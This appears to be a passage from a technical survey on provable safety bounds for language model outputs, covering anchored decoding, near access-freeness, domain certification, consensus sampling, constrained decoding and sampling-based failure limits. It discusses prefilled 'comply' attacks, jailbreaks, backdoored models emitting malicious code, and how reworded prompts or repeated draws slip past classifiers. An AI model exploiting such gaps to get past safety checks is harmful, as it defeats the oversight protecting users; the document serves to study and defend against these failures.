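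A teacher model that almost never writes harmful text may still continue it fluently from a student's harmful prefix, and its token scores would then reward the student for continuing. Before using a teacher for safety, a developer should test it on prefixes the student wrote, especially harmful ones.

Even in the successful run, distillation made correct answers much more frequent but did not enable the student to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem from the first student before training, and it solved 73 problems at least once. After training with one teacher, it solved 65 problems; with the other, it solved 63. All of these were among the original 73. The accuracy gain shrank as the number of samples grew and disappeared at the largest sample counts.

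### Rare failures in an average

Training maximises the average reward, whether rewards are given per token or per response, and that average can rise while rare harm becomes more common. Suppose a change to the model adds 0.002 to its mean helpfulness score and raises the probability of a harmful response from 0.0001 to 0.001. If the penalty for a harmful response is 1 point, the change raises the average reward by 0.0011, so training reinforces it. A penalty of 1,000 points would reverse that, but only if the training samples include harmful responses.

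The responses sampled for training may include very few harmful ones. Zheng, Lin and colleagues used 1,024 responses for each update, with 16 for each prompt. At a harm rate of 0.0009, as in the improved two-step model, a batch of that size contains about one harmful response. At a rate of one in a million, a harmful response appears about once in 1,000 updates. When all 16 responses to a prompt get the same score, each score equals the baseline, so the update for that prompt is zero, however large the penalty for a harmful response would have been.

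Prefixes have the same problem. As training makes "comply" rarer, the model gets less training on what to do after it, so prefilled openings are poorly covered. A developer can start some training responses with harmful openings, as recovery training does, and let the model continue. This covers only the openings the developer thought of, and any guarantee about other openings needs separate support.

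## Which methods bound the behavior of whole responses?

A limit on single tokens does add up to a limit on whole responses if it holds at every prefix, and not only at the prefixes somebody thought to train on. Suppose a developer trusts a weaker model, the safe model, and builds a system that never gives a token more than $e^c$ times the probability the safe model gives it. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so for a response of $T$ tokens

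$$P(y \mid x) \le e^{cT}\, P_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x).$$

Adding this up over all the responses in any set $E$, such as every working recipe for a poison, gives

$$P(E \mid x) \le e^{cT}\, P_{\text{safe}}(E \mid x).$$

The bound covers every wording of the harm, and nobody has to list them. But the factor grows exponentially with length:

| Limit per token, $c$ | Factor over 200 tokens | Factor over 1,000 tokens |
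|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | about $10^{43}$ |

If the safe model produces a harmful response once in a million, $c = 0.01$ limits the system to about seven harmful responses in a million when responses are 200 tokens long. At $c = 0.1$, the bound on the probability of harm exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

A training loss cannot enforce a limit on the ratio between the model's and the safe model's token probabilities at every prefix. It covers only the prefixes in training, and its average can be low even if the ratio at one prefix is high. Decoding software can enforce the limit because it only has to handle the current prefix. At each step, it runs both models, compares their next-token distributions and lowers the probability of any token above the limit before sampling. If a caller prefills the response with "comply", the software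 applies the same limit to the tokens that follow. The bound is then relative to how the safe model continues after "comply", so a model that is safe only at the start of a response would be a poor choice of safe model.

### Capping a capable model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books. The safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The risky model is far more capable but has memorized parts of some novels.

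They prove the bound above and work out the best way to apply the cap. The software multiplies all the risky model's probabilities by a common number, cuts each one off at $e^c$ times the safe model's probability, and chooses the number so that the results sum to one. Here is an invented example with $c = 0.1$:

| Next token | Risky model | Safe model | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word of the novel | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
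| First alternative | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.593 |
| Second alternative | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.396 |

The memorized word almost disappears, while the alternatives keep the risky model's relative preferences.

In most of their experiments, He, Hayase and colleagues limit the KL divergence from the safe model instead of the largest ratio. Token divergences also add up over a response, but they limit only the average log-ratio. If the safe model would write a passage with probability $10^{-100}$, a total limit of 20 on the log-ratio keeps the passage's probability below $10^{-91}$, while a total KL limit of 20 allows a probability of about 9%. The researchers prefer the KL version because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, where courts ask about overall similarity.

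They tested limits from 0.1 to 20 per token on responses of up to 200 tokens. In the worst-case version, even the strictest limit lets a 200-token response be up to 485 million times as likely as under the safe model. This can still be a strong guarantee against verbatim copying. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 0.05, it writes the whole passage with probability of about $10^{-260}$, which remains negligible after multiplying by 485 million. But for a harm that can be worded in many ways, the safe model's total probability might be one in a million, and multiplying that by 485 million gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

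The method also carries unused allowance forward, which weakens the protection for short passages. With an allowance of 1 per token, a response that has used none of it by token 180 has almost the full 200 left for its last 20 tokens. The safe model might write a particular 20-token passage there with probability $10^{-26}$, but multiplying that by $e^{200}$ gives a bound far above 1, which doesn't limit the probability at all. A fixed cap of 1 at each token would keep the probability below about $10^{-17}$. Carrying the allowance forward still gave a better trade-off between copying and quality in the paper's tests, despite the weaker guarantee.

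With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, the method closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models. At that level, web searches supported 53% of the claims in its biographies, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone. The loss of knowledge is harder to avoid, because a rare fact that only the large model has learned looks much like a memorized passage.

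### Near access-freeness

The comparison with a safe model comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They call a model $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, no response is more than $2^k$ times as likely as it would be under a model trained without that work.

Training a separate model without each work would take far too long, so they split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If every work appears in only one half, one of the two models has never seen it. For each whole response, their first algorithm takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and rescales:

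$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}, \qquad k_x = \log_2 \frac{1}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the overlap between the two models. Suppose each model recites a different memorized text half the time and otherwise writes the same ordinary text. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each text removes both memorized texts, so the overlap is 0.5 and $k_x$ is 1.

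Nobody can compute the overlap over all possible texts, so a second algorithm uses rejection sampling. It draws a complete response from a model trained on all the data and accepts it only if its probability under that model is at most $2^k$ times its probability under each half-model. Otherwise it draws again. If it accepts a share $\nu$ of the draws, it needs $1/\nu$ attempts on average, and the guarantee weakens from $k$ to $k + \log_2(1/\nu)$.

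Vyas and colleagues tried this on an image model that had memorized two pictures. With $k = 500$, the algorithm rejected 3.5% of images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. They estimate that a model without access to a given image would produce it with probability around $2^{-7680}$, so even after multiplying by the bound's factor of $2^{501}$, the probability is at most around $2^{-7179}$.

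Their language experiment applied the first algorithm token by token. For models with 350 million parameters, the average $k$ at a token was 7% of the entropy of the next-token distribution, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than either half-model. These results are encouraging, but the 7% figure is an average over prefixes and does not cap $k$ at every prefix.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still copy its training data word for word. With some training algorithms, a prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, is enough to reproduce the work. The theorem by Vyas and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because $k_x$ can be large for a particular prompt. Suppose one half-model always outputs a passage, and the other gives that passage a probability of $2^{-100}$. The passage is then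 the only text both can produce, so rescaling gives it a probability of 1. The bound still holds, with $k_x = 100$.

In Cohen's second failure, a user with a fixed list of prompts can extract a few bits of the training data from each response and assemble them into a copy. Cohen proposes differential privacy instead, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model. It protects against both failures, but only if no copyrighted work influences more than one training example.

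### Certifying that a model stays on topic

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use the same comparison to keep, say, a medical chatbot from helping with tax fraud. Their safe model is a small "guide" $G$ trained only on text from the intended domain. The algorithm, VALID, draws a response $y$ of $N$ tokens from the main model $L$ and accepts it if

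$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN.$$

After up to $T$ rejected attempts, it declines to answer. An attempt can return $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so the resulting system $M$ satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so no jailbreak can raise the right-hand side of the bound. The bound therefore covers every possible prompt, which no test can do.

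Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With $k$ set to reject 10% of good on-topic text, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic texts in every domain. For medicine, they paired Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters and measured how much VALID reduced performance on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counting a correct answer only if VALID accepted it.

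| Largest bound on any off-topic test response | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

Each of these bounds limits the probability of one specific response. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That bound is low enough if only one response is forbidden. If a thousand are forbidden, each with a bound of $10^{-9}$, the certificate allows up to 315 forbidden responses a year, and off-topic behavior can be worded in far more than a thousand ways.

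Adding up the bound over all forbidden texts gives a valid limit on their total probability, but the limit is far too loose. In the medical test, the value of $k$ that best separated on-topic from off-topic text was 5.35, which allows a factor of 41 per token, or about $10^{161}$ over 100 tokens. For the limit to fall below 1, the guide's total probability for all forbidden texts of that length would have to be below $10^{-161}$. So even a method with a valid theorem for every prompt still has the problem of many wordings.

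Because the guide ignores the prompt, it gives "Once a year" the same score whether the question is about filing tax returns, where the answer is fine, or "How often should I shower?", where it is bad. The guide is also too limited to distinguish good medical advice from bad advice that sounds similar. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the method can keep a model from discussing other topics but probably can't align it.

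### Agreement among several models

The methods so far need one particular model to be safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from several models, of which at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response and looks up its probability under every model. It accepts with probability

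$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}}.$$

After $R$ unsuccessful rounds, the algorithm abstains. Suppose one of three models has a backdoor and writes a certain malicious program half the time, while the other two would each write it with probability $10^{-9}$. With $s = 2$, the algorithm accepts that program with probability $6 \times 10^{-9}$.

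In any round, the chance of drawing and accepting a given response equals the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't exceed the response's average probability under the $s$ safest models. Adding up over all harmful responses and all $R$ rounds shows that the total risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of those $s$ models. The bound covers every wording of a harmful response and has no length term.

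Response length instead affects how often the algorithm abstains. Suppose two safe models' next-token distributions differ by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.02 at every prefix. Their overlap over 1,000 tokens is then at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. With two safe models out of three, the algorithm would need about 46,000 rounds to guarantee an answer even 63% of the time, which would also multiply the risk bound by about 46,000. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models may have very little overlap on long text. The method is better suited to short factual answers and yes-or-no decisions.

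Their main test used images, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in each picture. The algorithm returned none of the doctored images in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. The method is better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on most of the models leaves too few safe ones. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the original algorithm isn't robust or practical enough to deploy and proposes a version that also identifies which models are unsafe for a given task.

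### Rejecting responses and masking tokens

If software can recognize bad responses, the simplest approach is to generate complete responses until one passes the check. Accepted responses keep their relative probabilities, so the result is exactly the model's distribution given that the response passes. But this can take many attempts, averaging 100 if only 1% of responses pass.

Masking is faster. At each step, the software rules out every token that would make an acceptable completion impossible, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. Developers use it to make models write valid code or data formats. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the output always obeys the specified grammar. This guarantee covers the whole response, for a property that software can check exactly.

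But masking changes how often each acceptable response comes out. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 valid strings that should each have a probability of 1/17. If only one of them starts with 0, and the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at the first step, masking produces that string half the time. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model can choose an opening because of a likely ending that the mask later forbids. The model then finishes with an ending it would rarely have chosen.

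This distortion can be dangerous when the list of forbidden texts is incomplete. In the two-step example, "comply" could be followed by a listed harmful wording with probability 0.8, an unlisted harmful wording with probability 0.1, and a harmless continuation with probability 0.1.

| | No control | Reject listed wording | Mask listed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with "comply" | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
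| Listed harm | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted harm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Total harm | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Rejection discards the decision to comply along with the harmful text, whereas masking keeps that decision and forces a different ending. Masking therefore makes the unlisted harm five times as likely as it was without masking. If a caller prefills "comply", rejection loses its advantage, and the probability of harm is 0.5 with either method.

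To remove the distortion, the software would have to weight each token by the probability that the model then finishes acceptably, which here is 1 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "comply". *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that computing this exactly is generally impractical because it involves all possible completions. It instead leaves the mask in place and trains the model with rewards for whole outputs.

When the check makes mistakes, redrawing after a rejection raises the chance of returning a harmful response. Suppose a jailbreak makes 90% of responses harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and passes every harmless response. If the system abstains after one rejection, the user gets a harmful response 4.5% of the time. If it keeps drawing until something passes, that rises to 31%, because most draws are harmful and each is another chance for a harmful response to get through. This is why the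 bounds for VALID and consensus sampling grow with the number of attempts.

### Blocking phrases during generation

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses blocking to make a model appear to have forgotten something, without changing its weights. A classifier checks whether the prompt asks about forbidden material. If it does, the software finds the most similar stored answer and extracts its key phrases. While the model writes, the software discards any candidate text that matches one of these phrases, or whose last word is too close to one in meaning.

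On TOFU, Llama-2-7B's answers about one group of authors it was meant to forget had a word overlap of 0.99 with the stored answers before blocking and 0.39 after. A model retrained without those authors scored 0.41. The scores for general ability and for the other authors did not change, presumably because the classifier did not flag those prompts.

GUARD has no probability bound like those above. If the classifier misses a reworded question, the original model answers it with nothing blocked. If the classifier catches the question, the response can't contain a listed phrase verbatim, but it can still describe the same fact. Deng and colleagues write that the procedure ensures the model never produces the sensitive content, but this is true only of text that their matching rules recognize. The mid-response checks in *Any-Depth Alignment* have the same limitation.

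### A budget for harm

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats generation as a constrained decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action is a token, and a separate cost model gives each token a harm score of zero or more. The aim is to generate the most helpful response whose total harm score stays within a budget $d$.

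An ordinary constraint would limit only the average cost. With a budget of 10, it would allow one response in 100 to cost 900 if the rest cost nothing. Ji and colleagues want every response to stay within the budget, apart from a set with probability zero, which is what "almost surely" means. They therefore add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and update it after each token:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \text{cost}_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

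Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Once the budget runs out, the response gets an infinite penalty, so any positive probability of overspending makes the expected penalty infinite. A decoding policy with a finite expected penalty therefore stays within budget almost surely.

The proof assumes that such a policy exists, which fails if a prompt has no acceptable response. It also assumes some technical continuity conditions, and that the network's internal state captures everything needed to predict costs and later text. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost at token 500 counts for less than 1% of its full value, so a guarantee about harm late in a response needs $\gamma$ very close to 1.

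In practice, nobody can find the optimal policy over all texts. The working system, InferenceGuard, replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches a limited set of candidate continuations. When costs are available only for finished responses, a small trained network predicts whether each candidate will stay within budget. The theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

With a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B stayed within budget, as did 100% from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Both results were better than those of the other methods tested, but about 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses went over budget, which is far from staying within it "almost surely".

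Even a perfect search could return a harmful response if the cost model gave it a low cost, and the system would count that response as safe. The search may even favor such responses, because it looks through many candidates for helpful ones that the cost model rates as harmless. The same model computed the reported safety rates, so the experiment can't reveal the cost model's mistakes. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which would be a harder test, to future work.

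### How much a clean test supports

Even without a theorem, a developer can bound a failure rate by sampling. If none of $n$ independent samples fails, the failure rate $p$ is at most about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting the chance of seeing no failures, $(1-p)^n$, to 0.05. It is the zero-failure case of the bound that Scholten and colleagues use for unlearning.

| Samples without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
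|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row corresponds to the image test by Kalai and colleagues, who give a limit of 12% because they use a two-sided interval. The second corresponds to the 2,000-image sample from Vyas and colleagues. Both samples are too small to show much about rare failures, and the bounds on those come mostly from the theorems.

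The limit applies only to the prompts and decoding rule in the test, so it does not cover new jailbreaks that someone searches for. If testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic, the limit covers only the average failure rate on that traffic, and a rare prompt could still fail every time. To be 95% confident that every one of 1,000 chosen prompts fails at most 0.1% of the time, a tester would need about 9,900 samples per prompt, or 9.9 million in total, with no failures.

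The improved model in the two-step example does harm in 0.09% of ordinary responses and would pass a test of 3,000 samples about 7% of the time. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses, 3,000 unflagged responses support an upper limit of 0.125% on the harmful response rate, instead of 0.1%.

The composition bound requires a failure rate for the safe model, which sampling can supply. If the safe model produces 3,000 clean responses, its failure rate is at most 0.1%. A system that stays within $c = 0.01$ of it per token over 200 tokens then has a failure rate at most 7.4 times as high, or 0.74%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 22 million clean responses from the safe model. The factor of 7.4 holds for every prompt, but the safe model's measured rate holds only for the prompts in the test.
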